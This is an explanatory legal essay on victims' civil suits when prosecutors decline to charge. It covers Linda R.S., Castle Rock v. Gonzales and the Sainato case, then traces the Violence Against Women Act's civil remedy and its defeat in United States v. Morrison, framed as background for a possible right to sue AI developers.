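# Civil suits when prosecutors do not act: the Violence Against Women Act remedy and a right to sue AI developers

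## What can a victim do when prosecutors do not act?

In the United States, a public prosecutor usually decides whether to bring a criminal case, and lawyers call a decision not to bring one a declination. The victim of an assault cannot overrule a declination, but can usually sue the attacker for money in a separate civil case without the prosecutor's consent. In 1994 Congress passed the Violence Against Women Act (VAWA), one section of which let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers under federal law. Victims could use it whether or not a prosecutor had declined the case, although people sometimes describe it as a remedy for declined cases. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck the section down in *United States v. Morrison*, holding that Congress had no power to enact it. Anyone who now wants Congress to create a right to sue the companies that build AI systems has to take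 that ruling into account.

### Why prosecutors may decline

Most violent crime falls under state law and goes to local prosecutors, but the U.S. Department of Justice has published detailed guidance on how federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Its *Principles of Federal Prosecution* first requires probable cause, the level of suspicion that justifies an arrest warrant. The prosecutor must also believe that an unbiased jury would more likely than not find the person guilty beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the conviction would survive an appeal. Even then, the prosecutor should decline the case if it would serve no substantial federal interest, if another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or if an adequate alternative exists outside the criminal law.

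Limited resources are part of the reason prosecutors do not act. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges in its manual for prosecutors that federal resources "are not sufficient to permit prosecution of every alleged offense." The manual lists nine considerations for deciding whether to prosecute, including the interests of any victims, enforcement priorities and the probable sentence. But it creates no enforceable rights, and government lawyers have instructions to oppose anyone who goes to court to complain that a prosecutor ignored it.

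Local prosecutors can decline a case for reasons unrelated to whether the crime happened. A 2020 manual for prosecutors in Los Angeles County lists codes for recording these decisions. "Interest of justice" covers, for instance, a suspect who is already serving a long sentence for another crime. A catch-all code is mainly for cases in which the legal deadline for charges has passed or the office has no jurisdiction. Judy Huth went to the police with her accusation against the comedian Bill Cosby after the deadline had passed, so no prosecution followed. In 2022, a civil jury found that Cosby had molested her in 1975, when she was 16, and awarded her $500,000, DW reported. An outsider often cannot tell whether prosecutors declined a case because they doubted the evidence or because the deadline had passed.

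### Why a victim cannot compel them

The leading case on whether a court can make a prosecutor bring charges concerned child support. Texas made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in the county jail, for a parent to wilfully fail to support a child, but the Texas courts read the law to cover only the children of married parents. An unmarried mother asked the local district attorney to charge her child's father. When the district attorney refused, she asked a federal court to forbid him to decline because the parents were unmarried. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that she had no standing, meaning no injury of the kind that entitles a person to a federal court's decision.

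The majority accepted that the father's failure to pay had injured the mother, but found that she had not shown a link between that injury and the district attorney's refusal to prosecute. The Texas offence carried a fixed penalty and was complete as soon as a parent failed to pay, so the father could not have got out of jail by paying. Prosecution would have jailed him, but the Court called the prospect that it would also produce support "speculative." Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, added more broadly that a private citizen has no "judicially cognizable interest," meaning one that a court will recognise, in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. Federal judges were still quoting that line in 2026.

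Justice Byron White, in dissent, found the reasoning odd. Legislatures threaten people with jail because they expect the threat to change behaviour, and Texas evidently expected it to work on married fathers. White also pointed out that if a state made it a crime to murder white people only, the majority's logic seemed to prevent Black residents from challenging the law. His objection has force against the Court's account of cause and effect, but less against the outcome in an ordinary case, where the victim does not allege a discriminatory law and simply wants the prosecutor to weigh the evidence differently.

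Three decades later, Jessica Gonzales sued a Colorado town instead of asking a court to order a prosecution. Its police had not enforced a restraining order against her estranged husband. According to her complaint, which the courts had to take as true at that stage, he took their three daughters from outside the family home on a June evening in 1999. She called the police at about 7:30 and showed the order to the officers who came. They said they could do nothing and suggested she call back if the girls were not home by ten. Her husband then told her by phone that he was with the girls at an amusement park in Denver. She called the police again at 8:30, 10:10 and midnight. Shortly before one in the morning she went to the station, where an officer took a report and then went to dinner. At 3:20 her husband drove to the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls' bodies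 in his truck.

Colorado law provided that an officer "shall arrest" a person who violates a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. Gonzales argued that this entitled her to enforcement, and that the entitlement was property the town could not take from her without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim by seven votes to two in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, relied on a long tradition of police discretion that applies even where a statute appears to command an arrest. He added that even if arrest were mandatory, the protected person would not necessarily be entitled to enforcement, because the criminal law ordinarily serves the public. The Colorado statute let a protected person "initiate" civil contempt proceedings against the restrained person, but only "request" that a prosecutor start criminal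 ones, and it gave her no power even to request an arrest.

Justice John Paul Stevens answered that this overlooked the history. States had passed a wave of mandatory-arrest laws in the 1980s and 1990s because police treated domestic violence as a private family matter, and the whole purpose of those laws was to remove police discretion. Stevens seems to be right about the history. The majority conceded that some states' courts had found their domestic-violence arrest laws "more mandatory" than the older kind. But the ruling stands, and it closed off almost all federal due process claims of this sort.

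The U.S. Supreme Court noted that states remain free to give victims "personally enforceable remedies," and cited state decisions that had allowed suits over unenforced restraining orders. In one of them, from Tennessee, the order had created a special duty to the woman it protected. A state can therefore make its police liable for damages. In federal court, at least, a victim's interest in seeing someone arrested or charged does not give her a legal claim against the officials who failed to act.

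### Suing the attacker instead

The victim can still sue the attacker, and perhaps others who share responsibility for the harm. A civil suit differs from a prosecution in ways that are important to the victim.

| | Criminal case | Civil suit |
|--|--|--|
| Who brings it | A prosecutor, in the name of the state or the United States | The injured person |
| Burden of proof | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | Usually a "preponderance of the evidence": more likely than not |
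| Remedy | Prison, probation or a fine | Usually money damages, sometimes a court order |
| Who pays | Taxpayers fund the case; fines go to the government, though a judge may order some repayment to the victim | The plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyer funds the case; a losing defendant or an insurer owes the damages |

A case from Louisville, Kentucky, illustrates most of these differences. Jennifer Sainato, who was visiting for work in January 2018, told police that a fellow hotel guest, Nikola Jajic, had raped her in her room. He said the sex was consensual. Louisville Public Media's *$1.2 million verdict against man accused of rape brings 'some solace'* (2023) reports that the police interviewed Jajic once, by telephone, six months later. The next day the detective called to tell him that she and a prosecutor had decided it was not "a good case to try," but nobody told Sainato. The police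 then closed the file "by exception." The FBI reserves that category for cases in which officers have identified a suspect and have probable cause but cannot make an arrest for an exceptional reason, such as the suspect's death. Louisville police closed three times as many rape cases by exception as by arrest, usually because a prosecutor had declined the case.

Sainato sued in December 2018. Her main claim was battery, the civil wrong of touching a person unlawfully. The trial was five years after the night in question. One juror told Louisville Public Media that the jury was at first split six to six on whether there had been sexual contact without consent. A verdict needed only nine of the twelve votes, while a criminal conviction would have needed all twelve. After three days, the jury found for Sainato on the battery claim and awarded her $1,121,000 in compensation and $50,000 in punitive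 damages.

The jury started at six to six and ended up divided, even under the lower standard of proof. That is roughly what one would expect if a criminal jury would not have convicted, so the verdict does not prove that the prosecutor judged the case badly. The better criticism is of the investigation. A civil plaintiff can sue without the state's permission, but she may well need its evidence. The police gathered none on the night and never interviewed the bartender who served them both, so five years later Sainato's lawyers had to work with what was left.

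The jurors also assigned Sainato 45% of the fault, so the trial judge reduced the award to $666,550. Both sides appealed. In *Nikola Jajic v. Jennifer Sainato* (2025), the Kentucky Court of Appeals found enough evidence for the battery verdict and rejected all of Jajic's arguments for a new trial. But it ordered a new trial on Sainato's appeal, because a battery victim who has done no wrong herself cannot share the fault, and the mistaken instruction had probably affected the jury's figure for damages. The ruling left Sainato without a final judgment seven years after the night at the hotel.

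Sainato might not have collected anyway. Jajic's lawyer said after the verdict that his client had no insurance to cover the claims and no money to pay them. She had also sued the hotel's owners and operators, who presumably had money, but those claims failed. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim before trial, and the Kentucky Court of Appeals agreed, because Kentucky businesses must protect guests only from crimes they could reasonably have anticipated, and the staff had no warning about Jajic. The jury rejected a separate claim that the bar had served someone visibly drunk.

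A victim can sometimes win damages from a company that is legally responsible for the attacker's conduct. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to Jaylynn Dean, a passenger whose driver had raped her. Dean had reported the assault to the police, but prosecutors never charged the driver, and according to The Independent her lawsuit did not name him either. Uber has long argued that it is not liable for its drivers' misconduct because they are independent contractors (Fortune, 2026). The jury nonetheless held Uber liable because it found that the driver was the company's "apparent agent", which roughly means someone whom a passenger could reasonably take to be acting for the company. Courthouse News reported that the same jurors rejected Dean's claims of negligence and defective design and awarded no punitive damages, though she had asked for more than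 $120 million. Whether a plaintiff gets paid can depend as much on the choice of defendant and legal theory as on the facts of the assault.

### Where a right to sue comes from

Sainato's battery claim was a tort claim. Tort law is the state law of civil wrongs, which judges have developed over centuries and legislatures have amended. Every state's tort law already covers assault, so a victim usually needs no new statute to sue. A legislature can also create a private right of action, which lets an injured person, and not only the government, sue to enforce a law. Congress has done this many times. Gonzales sued under one such law, an 1871 statute now known as Section 1983, which allows suits against people who use state authority to violate federal rights. But when Congress forbids something and provides only for the government to enforce the ban, the people it protects generally cannot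 sue under it.

The difference between state tort law and a federal right is partly practical. Tort rules and filing deadlines vary from state to state, while Congress can set one rule for the whole country and open the federal courts to it. A federal right also avoids the obstacle in *Linda R.S.*, because the plaintiff seeks compensation from the person who hurt her and asks nothing of the prosecutor. In a footnote to that decision, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that Congress may create legal rights whose violation gives a person standing, even where no injury would have existed without the statute. A person with broken bones can already show an injury, and Congress can add a federal claim for it.

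But Congress cannot create a right to sue wherever it sees a need. State legislatures have a general power to pass laws for the public's welfare, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so every federal right to sue must rest on one of those powers. Two of them matter most here.

The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have read it to cover the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move through them, and activities that substantially affect that commerce. Much of modern federal regulation depends on it, including laws on workplaces and consumer products.

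The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws, and section 5 lets Congress enforce those guarantees by "appropriate legislation." The guarantees restrain only governments and their officials, a limit called the state action requirement. This makes it hard to use section 5 as the basis for a law that lets one private person sue another.

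Congress relied on both powers in 1994, and in *Morrison* the Supreme Court held that neither was enough. A right to sue AI developers would start from different facts. The injured person might be a bystander who had never used the system, and the defendant would usually be a company selling a product across state lines rather than a man with no insurance or money to pay. What does the failure of the 1994 remedy show about how to write such a right so that it survives in court and gets injured people paid?

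## What did the Violence Against Women Act let victims do, and why?

President Bill Clinton signed the Violence Against Women Act on 13 September 1994. Most of it dealt with grants, shelters, training and new federal crimes, at an authorised cost of about $1.6 billion over six years. The civil remedy, which is about a page long, has been unusable since 2000, but its text remains in the U.S. Code's *Crime Control and Law Enforcement* title, with a note on its constitutionality.

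### The text, clause by clause

The section starts with the two constitutional powers Congress relied on. It then gives everyone in the United States "the right to be free from crimes of violence motivated by gender." Both men and women could sue under it.

Victims could sue the person who committed the crime, whether a private individual or an official using state authority. Older laws were narrower. Section 1983 requires state authority, and another law from the years after the Civil War requires a conspiracy, so neither covers most violence against women, which is committed by one private man acting alone. But the Act's civil remedy contained nothing about employers, universities or anyone else who might share the blame, so a plaintiff who wanted money from an institution had to sue under another law.

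A "crime of violence" meant an act that would be a felony against a person, or a felony against property that put someone at serious risk of injury. The definition also covered acts that would be felonies "but for the relationship" between attacker and victim. This clause was aimed at laws that protected husbands. Goldscheid (2000), in *United States v. Morrison and the Civil Rights Remedy*, counted seven states that in 1990 still barred prosecuting a man for raping his wife, and 26 more that allowed it only in limited circumstances. In those states, a woman could sue under federal law over something her state did not treat as a crime.

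The hardest part for a plaintiff was proving motive. She had to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the attacker acted because of gender and that the crime was "due, at least in part, to an animus based on the victim's gender." The section expressly excluded "random acts of violence unrelated to gender." A state battery claim like Jennifer Sainato's requires no proof of gender motive. *No Civilized System of Justice* (Goldfarb, 2000) lists the evidence of motive that judges accepted: insults about the victim's sex, attacks on several women, attempts to force a woman into a traditional role, and the sexual nature of the assault itself.

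Victims could sue even if no prosecutor had declined their case. The Act did not require criminal proceedings either: "Nothing in this section requires a prior criminal complaint, prosecution, or conviction." Its definition of a crime of violence applied whether or not anyone had brought charges.

The mistaken description probably comes from how supporters argued for the law. Sally Goldfarb was then a lawyer at the NOW Legal Defense and Education Fund, a women's rights group that lobbied for the bill. In *Prepared Statement of Sally Goldfarb* (1993), she told a House subcommittee that federal civil rights laws serve as a "back-up" when a state's justice system cannot protect victims. Such failures were a reason to pass the law, but Congress did not require a plaintiff to prove that the state's justice system had failed.

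A plaintiff who won could receive compensatory and punitive damages, attorney's fees, and a court order or declaration. Plaintiffs generally had four years to sue, often longer than state law allowed for an assault claim. They could sue in state or federal court, and the defendant could not move a state case to federal court. The Act did not give federal judges hearing these suits power over divorce, alimony, the division of marital property or child custody.

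### The evidence before Congress

Congress held nine hearings over four years and heard from more than a hundred witnesses, according to Goldscheid, who later helped write Christy Brzonkala's brief to the Supreme Court. Congress was relying on two powers and needed evidence for each. Bias among police, prosecutors and judges was relevant to the Fourteenth Amendment because it is conduct by state officials, while lost work and medical bills were relevant to the Commerce Clause.

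Much of the evidence of bias came from the states. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Response to Rape* (1993) cites reports on gender bias in the courts of fifteen states, many of which the states' highest courts had commissioned. The reports found that officials often treated crimes that mainly affect women less seriously than comparable crimes against men. A Florida commission found that prosecutors did not file charges in rapes by acquaintances because they thought convictions were unlikely.

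That finding is awkward, because a Florida prosecutor who correctly predicted that a jury would blame the victim may not have been prejudiced himself, yet the victim would still have got nothing. The reports also left out most of the country, and the Supreme Court later counted that against the law because it applied everywhere.

The Senate Judiciary Committee staff added accounts from rape crisis centres in twelve states. In one, a prosecutor let a man who had raped his former fiancée plead guilty to "unlawful restraint" and remarked that she had slept with him before. He served six months and a day. The staff gave no names, and the accounts came from the victims' side, so they show the kind of thing that happened but not how often.

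The report's best-known figure was that 98% of rape victims never see their attacker caught, convicted and locked up. Staff working for Senator Joseph Biden, the bill's chief sponsor, calculated it by multiplying four rates from different places.

| Stage | Rate | Where it came from | Remaining from 100 rapes |
|--|--|--|--|
| Victim reports the rape | 16% | A 1992 national survey of women | 16 |
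| Police make an arrest | 38% | FBI totals for 1990: 39,160 arrests, 102,555 reported rapes | 6.1 |
| Court convicts | 43% | The staff's data from ten states | 2.6 |
| Offender goes to jail or prison | 76% | The staff's data from eighteen states | 2.0 |

Each of these rates has a weakness. The first comes from a single survey, although the staff thought it conservative. It also has the largest effect on the result, because 84 of the 100 cases were never reported to the police. Without the unreported rapes, the share of cases that ended in incarceration rises from 2% to 12%. The staff argued that women don't report rapes because they expect the system to fail them. This is surely true of some women, but their number can't be calculated from these rates.

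The arrest rate is one national total divided by another and does not follow individual cases. The FBI's rate of solved cases was higher, partly because it included cases that police had closed without an arrest, as Louisville police did with Sainato's. The conviction rate comes from the states that had usable records, and half the cases came from California and New York. It covers only convictions for forcible rape, so it presumably misses men who went to jail after pleading guilty to a lesser crime. The staff estimated the share of rapes that lead to a conviction, but the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs Bill to Allow Suits Against Rapists* reported the estimate, 2.5%, as the share of rapists who are ever convicted. The two shares can differ because a man who rapes several women may be convicted of only one attack.

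Comparisons between crimes are better evidence because they start from cases already in the courts. In the staff's data, 43% of rape cases ended in a conviction, compared with 61% of robbery cases and 69% of murder cases. Courts or prosecutors dismissed 48% of rape cases before trial, compared with 37% of robbery cases and 22% of murder cases. A rape case was therefore about 30% more likely than a robbery case to be dismissed, which is the figure in the report's summary. The report's main text says "nearly 40%," and a later Senate report repeated the larger figure.

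The gap between rape and other violent crimes opened mostly before indictment. After a felony indictment, conviction rates were 82% for rape, 85% for robbery and 84% for murder, according to federal statistics. So juries do not seem to have been the main direct obstacle, though prosecutors may have dropped cases they expected juries to reject. Some of the gap may also have arisen because evidence of rape was harder to obtain, and the figures do not separate that from prejudice.

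The cost estimates were much weaker. A 1990 Senate report said that "partial estimates" put the cost of violent crime against women at $3 billion a year or more. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff put health care and related costs of family violence at $5 billion to $10 billion and credited "one study," but the endnote cites an article in *American Medical News*, a trade newspaper. The two estimates cover different things, so neither confirms the other. The true cost was surely large, but Congress was resting a constitutional argument partly on these numbers and could have found better ones.

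State officials also supported the law, even though it was said to threaten the states' authority. Forty-one attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 38 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, said in a signed letter that existing ways of dealing with violence against women were inadequate and that they supported a federal civil rights remedy.

### The judges' objections

The strongest opposition came from judges. In 1991 the Judicial Conference of the United States, which makes policy for the federal courts, passed a resolution against the civil remedy. The Conference of Chief Justices, its counterpart for the state courts, also lobbied against it. Both feared that the remedy would bring family disputes into federal court, and both predicted that wives would use the threat of a federal suit as a "bargaining tool" in divorce settlements. The federal judges also worried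 about their crowded dockets. A spokesman for the state chief justices thought the remedy would add a claim to "many if not most" divorces. In his 1991 year-end report, Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who later wrote the *Morrison* opinion, urged Congress not to pass the remedy.

Biden called the bargaining argument "outrageous," but the sponsors compromised. In May 1993 they narrowed the Senate bill to crimes against people and property crimes that endanger people. They deleted a presumption that rape is motivated by gender and added the animus requirement. According to Goldfarb, the Judicial Conference had also wanted the limits on divorce claims and the ban on moving cases from state to federal court. She attributes its shift to neutrality in March 1993 to these compromises. The state chief justices remained opposed, while the National Association of Women Judges supported the remedy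 throughout.

The concessions put a heavier burden on plaintiffs. The original text would have presumed motive once a woman proved rape, but the final text required her to prove motive as well.

Goldfarb had told the House that the fear of crowded courts was misplaced. Victims could already sue under state law, but a commercial research firm had found only 255 civil jury trials for sexual assault in ten years. The count omits settlements and cases that judges decided alone, but even several times that number would have been small compared with the number of assaults. Her reasons for the low number would still apply under a federal law: victims feared the stigma, many attackers were never caught, and lawyers would hesitate to sue a man with no money. She added that some victims would value the vindication of a judgment even if they could not collect on it.

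### How often victims used it

Goldfarb's prediction held. Biden told the Supreme Court in a brief that there had been "far fewer than one hundred reported cases" in federal court since 1994. That count includes only cases in which a judge's decision was published or otherwise available, so it may miss suits that settled early. There is no official total for this remedy because the Bureau of Justice Statistics did not break down its published figures on federal civil rights suits by statute.

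A group of law professors calculated that 45% of the reported decisions arose at work, in other commercial settings or in education. Marriages did not account for most of the cases, as the judges had feared they would. Some cases did involve families, and some involved teenagers. In one, Legal Momentum, the later name of Goldfarb's old organisation, filed a brief supporting a fourteen-year-old girl who had sued a sixteen-year-old boy for sexual and emotional abuse.

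Few lawyers took these cases. Killmer and Newman (1999), in *VAWA*, told Colorado lawyers that even most civil rights attorneys had overlooked the remedy five years after it passed. *What Killed the Violence Against Women Act's Civil Rights Remedy*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, partly blames the remedy's supporters. They had promoted the law largely for its symbolism, and women's organisations did not then lead a broad campaign of lawsuits. Biden had said in 1993 that the bill's aim was "to raise the consciousness of the American public."

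Defendants raised another obstacle by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Goldfarb lists 23 cases in which courts ruled on that question, a large number given how few suits were brought under the law. A victim who sued therefore stood a good chance of having to defend the law itself before she could present her own evidence. Plaintiffs won 20 of the 23 rulings, but Christy Brzonkala lost on this question.

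### Christy Brzonkala's case

Brzonkala started at Virginia Tech, a state university, in the autumn of 1994. According to her complaint, two football players, Antonio Morrison and James Crawford, raped her in a dormitory that September, within half an hour of meeting her. This was nine days after Clinton signed the Act. She told nobody for several months and had no medical examination. Both men maintained their innocence, and Morrison said whatever happened was consensual.

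In early 1995 she complained to the university. Its judicial committee found too little evidence against Crawford, who had an alibi. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), Morrison admitted having sexual contact with her even though she had twice told him "no." The committee suspended him for two semesters, and the dean of students upheld the suspension on appeal.

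Morrison then hired a lawyer and threatened to sue, because the university had punished him under a sexual assault policy that it had not yet distributed to students in the new handbook. The university held a second hearing under an older policy. The committee again suspended him for two semesters, but changed the offence to "using abusive language" without explaining why. In August the provost set the suspension aside as excessive. Vertefeuille (1996) reported in *Players Are Not Indicted* that Morrison instead got probation and an hour of counselling. The university did not tell Brzonkala, who left after learning from a newspaper that he was coming back.

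She sued in December 1995, using the new remedy against the two men. The remedy did not cover institutions, so she sued the university under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. She sought $10 million from Morrison (The Virginian-Pilot, *Grand Jury Declines to Indict Va. Tech Players*, 1996) and an order to stop the university from handling sexual assault cases internally (Hayden, *A Suit Against a System*, 1996).

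The criminal investigation came after the lawsuit. In January 1996 Virginia's attorney general asked the state police to look into Brzonkala's allegations, and two months later they gave their findings to the local prosecutor, Phil Keith. He could have brought charges himself, but he took the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies a charge, because he considered it "a close call" whether there was even probable cause. Brzonkala and both players declined to testify, and Keith did not compel them. The time limit on lesser charges such as sexual battery had passed, so rape was the only charge left. On 10 April the grand jury declined to indict.

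The men's lawyers called this a vindication. Brzonkala's lawyer, Eileen Wagner, had not expected charges after eighteen months, and she praised the police investigation as fair. Brzonkala's suit continued. If the remedy had been available only after a prosecutor declined to bring charges, she could not have filed when she did, because no prosecutor had yet considered the case.

In July 1996 Judge Jackson Kiser held that Brzonkala had stated a valid claim under the Act, but that Congress had no constitutional power to create the remedy. He had also dismissed her claim against the university. In 1997 a divided three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, reversed him on both Congress's power and the university claim. Judge Michael Luttig dissented. The full court reheard the case and struck down the remedy on 5 March 1999, in an opinion by Luttig.

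Even that court agreed that her complaint met the terms of the statute. She alleged that Morrison had said in a dormitory dining room that he liked to get girls drunk, and had boasted crudely about what he did to them. The judges thought that this, if true, was enough to show gender animus. The university later settled its part of the case. The claim against the two men went to the Supreme Court before any court had heard evidence about what happened that night.

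## Why did the Supreme Court strike the remedy down?

The federal government joined Christy Brzonkala's case to defend the law, which is why the case is called United States v. Morrison. On 15 May 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against both by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, an early opponent of the remedy, wrote the majority opinion. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas joined it.

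Rehnquist accepted that judges should strike down an act of Congress only on "a plain showing" that Congress had exceeded its powers. He asked whether any power in the Constitution allowed Congress to legislate about this kind of violence. He did not object to civil suits as such, or to letting victims sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and the precedent he relied on most was about a criminal law.

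### The gun case

That precedent was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995). In March 1992 a senior at a San Antonio high school brought a concealed handgun and five bullets to school. Texas charged him but dropped the case the next day, after federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990. That law made it a crime to knowingly have a gun within 1,000 feet of a school. A federal judge sentenced him to six months in prison, but the same five justices who later decided *Morrison* held that Congress had no power to pass the law. For nearly sixty years before that, the Court had not struck down a federal law on private conduct for exceeding the commerce power.

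Rehnquist's opinion in *Lopez* sorted the older cases into three kinds of activity that Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause:

- **Use of the channels of interstate commerce**, such as the routes along which people and goods travel between states.
- **The instrumentalities of interstate commerce, and people or things moving in it.** Congress can protect these even from a purely local threat, so it can punish someone who destroys an aircraft or steals from an interstate shipment.
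- **Activities that substantially affect interstate commerce**, even if they take place within one state.

Brzonkala and the government defended the remedy only as a regulation of activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. They had little choice, because the remedy covered gender-motivated violence wherever it happened, and a plaintiff did not have to show that the attacker had crossed a state line or used anything that had crossed one.

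### Four considerations

In *Lopez*, the majority had given four reasons for finding the link between guns near schools and interstate commerce too weak. In *Morrison*, Rehnquist applied each of them to the 1994 remedy.

He began with the conduct. When the Court had upheld federal laws on local activity because of its effects elsewhere, the activity had been economic, such as coal mining, loan sharking, or running a hotel or restaurant. The most extreme example was *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, harvested wheat from about 12 acres more than his federal quota allowed. He sold some of his crop, fed some to his animals, and used some for flour at home. His surplus was too small to move the national price of wheat, but many farmers doing the same could move it, because a farmer who grows his own wheat does not need to buy it. The Court therefore added up the effects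 of all such farmers, a step lawyers call aggregation, and upheld the penalty against him.

Rehnquist wrote that gender-motivated crimes "are not, in any sense of the phrase, economic activity." The majority did "not adopt a categorical rule" against Congress relying on the combined effects of non-economic conduct. It observed only that the Court had never yet upheld a law on local activity on that basis.

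The remedy also had no jurisdictional element, which is a fact that a federal law requires someone to prove in each case to tie it to interstate commerce. Under an older gun law, for example, prosecutors had to show that a convicted felon's gun had some connection with commerce. In 1971 the Court set aside a conviction because they had proved only that he had the gun. Another part of the Violence Against Women Act did have a jurisdictional element. It made it a federal crime to cross a state line intending to injure, harass or intimidate a spouse or partner and then to commit a violent crime that injures them. Every federal appeals court that had considered this provision had upheld it. Congress evidently knew how to write the element but had left it out of the civil remedy. If Congress had put the same requirement in the remedy, most victims of local attacks could not have used it, and Brzonkala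 probably could not have either.

Congressional findings gave the civil remedy more support than the gun law had, but they did not save it. Congress made no findings about guns near schools when it passed the 1990 Act. It added some in 1994, in the same crime law that contained the Violence Against Women Act, but the government did not rely on them to make up for the earlier omission. For the civil remedy, Congress had found that violence kept women from travelling and working, lowered productivity and raised medical costs. Rehnquist did not dispute the figures. He wrote that whether an activity affects commerce enough for Congress to regulate it is "ultimately a judicial rather than a legislative question," and that the findings depended on reasoning the Court had already rejected. The Senate's cost estimates were poor, but better ones would probably not have changed the result.

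Rehnquist meant the reasoning that traces a crime's effects to the national economy. A man attacks a woman, and she misses work, needs a doctor and stops travelling alone. Her employer loses some output and an insurer pays some bills. Each step is plausible, and the losses across the country run to billions of dollars. Rehnquist objected that the same reasoning could connect almost anything people do to interstate commerce.

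If Congress could regulate local violence because its total cost to the economy is large, it could also write a national divorce law. Suppose a million couples divorce in a year, and each divorce costs $10,000 in lawyers' fees, moving expenses and lost work. One divorce makes no difference to the national economy, but together they cost $10 billion, the top of the range that the Senate staff gave for family violence. Rehnquist gave no figures, but he wrote that the combined economic effect of "marriage, divorce, and childrearing" was "undoubtedly significant." He also pointed out that gender-motivated violence is only a part of all violent crime. All violent crime must cost at least as much as that part, so on the government's theory Congress could punish every murder and assault in the country.

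Rehnquist wrote that Congress may have seen the danger of extending federal power into family law when it excluded divorce and custody claims from the Act. The exclusion did not save the law, because a future Congress could repeal it, and the limits on federal power are not "solely a matter of legislative grace."

The majority did not say how much weight each consideration carried, although Rehnquist called the non-economic nature of the conduct "central" to *Lopez*. The holding is fairly narrow in that it bars Congress from regulating non-economic, violent crime "based solely on" its combined effect on interstate commerce. The majority left open what Congress could do about economic conduct, or about violence with a link to interstate commerce proven in each case.

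### The Fourteenth Amendment

The government also argued that bias in the states' justice systems denied victims the equal protection of the laws, so section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment let Congress offer them, through a federal suit, the protection that state officials had withheld. The majority accepted that a "voluminous congressional record" supported the claim of bias, but it still rejected the remedy, relying mainly on two decisions from 1883.

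One precedent was the Supreme Court's *United States v. Harris*. According to the indictment, R. G. Harris and nineteen other men in Crockett County, Tennessee, beat four prisoners in a deputy sheriff's custody in August 1876 and killed one of them. Federal prosecutors charged the men under a law against conspiring to deprive people of the equal protection of the laws. The Court held the law unconstitutional because it punished private people regardless of what the state and its officers had done.

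The other was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Civil Rights Cases*, five disputes decided together. An 1875 Act had forbidden racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport, and let people who were refused service recover $500. The defendants included a man accused of refusing a Black customer a seat in the dress circle of a San Francisco theatre and a railroad whose conductor had kept a Black woman out of the ladies' car. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that "individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject matter of the amendment." Under it, Congress could only correct what states did wrong. He compared this limit to the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts. That ban lets Congress protect people against state laws that impair contracts, but nobody thinks it lets Congress take over enforcing every contract in the country.

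The government argued that the Court had in effect abandoned these two old decisions in 1966. In *United States v. Guest*, six of the nine justices had indicated, in two separate opinions, that Congress could punish private conspiracies against Fourteenth Amendment rights. Rehnquist replied that the Court had not needed to decide the point in *Guest*, because the indictment alleged that state officials had been involved. He added that three of the six had given no reasons. His account of *Guest* as a precedent is fair, but it does not show that the six were wrong.

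Rehnquist also argued, less convincingly, that the justices of 1883 deserved particular respect because they had lived through the adoption of the amendment. He quoted James Garfield and Charles Sumner to show what the Congresses of the 1870s, in which they served, were trying to do. Both had also sat in the Congress that proposed the amendment, so they knew the events at least as well as the justices did, and Sumner championed the bill that became the 1875 Act.

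But the quotations did help Rehnquist answer the government. It had argued that the 1883 cases were different because they involved no failure by state officials, whereas the 1994 Congress had documented such failures. Garfield had complained of the same kind of failure in 1871, saying that state laws were often fair as written but that officials neglected or refused to enforce them for some people. Rehnquist reasoned that this history could not save the 1994 remedy because it had not saved the laws of the 1870s.

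Even if the cases were different, he added, the remedy did not fit the problem. A law passed under section 5 must show "congruence and proportionality" between the constitutional wrong and the remedy. Here the wrong was bias by officials, but the remedy let victims sue their attackers. It had "no consequence whatever" for any Virginia official who had investigated Brzonkala's case or might have prosecuted it. It also applied in every state, although the findings did not show bias in all of them. The majority compared the remedy with laws the Court had upheld.

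| Law | Whom it restrained | Where it applied | Result |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ban on excluding jurors because of race (1875) | State officials | Everywhere | Upheld, 1880 |
| Ban on a literacy test that kept Puerto Ricans from voting (1965) | New York election officials | New York, as the majority described it | Upheld, 1966 |
| Voting rules for states with a history of discrimination (1965) | State officials | Those states | Upheld, 1966 |
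| Ban on private conspiracies against equal protection (1871) | Private people | Everywhere | Struck down, 1883 |
| Ban on discrimination in inns, theatres and transport (1875) | Private businesses and their staff | Everywhere | Struck down, 1883 |
| Civil remedy for gender-motivated violence (1994) | Mainly private attackers | Everywhere | Struck down, 2000 |

The juror law is hard to reconcile with the majority's objection to the remedy's nationwide reach. It covered the courts of "any State," and the Court upheld it, so nationwide reach alone cannot make a law invalid. Rehnquist cited the case when he discussed laws that restrain officials, but not when he discussed geography. The remedy's more important defect seems to have been that it allowed suits against private individuals rather than state officials.

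### Would a narrower remedy have survived?

Congress could have let victims sue only in states where evidence showed that officials failed to prosecute these crimes because of bias. That limit would have met the objection that the remedy applied nationwide, and Bradley's 1883 opinion gives some support for it. He objected that the 1875 Act applied equally in states with "the justest laws" and did not depend on any wrong by a state. Where a state's laws failed to protect someone, he wrote, "his remedy will be found in the corrective legislation" that Congress had passed or might pass.

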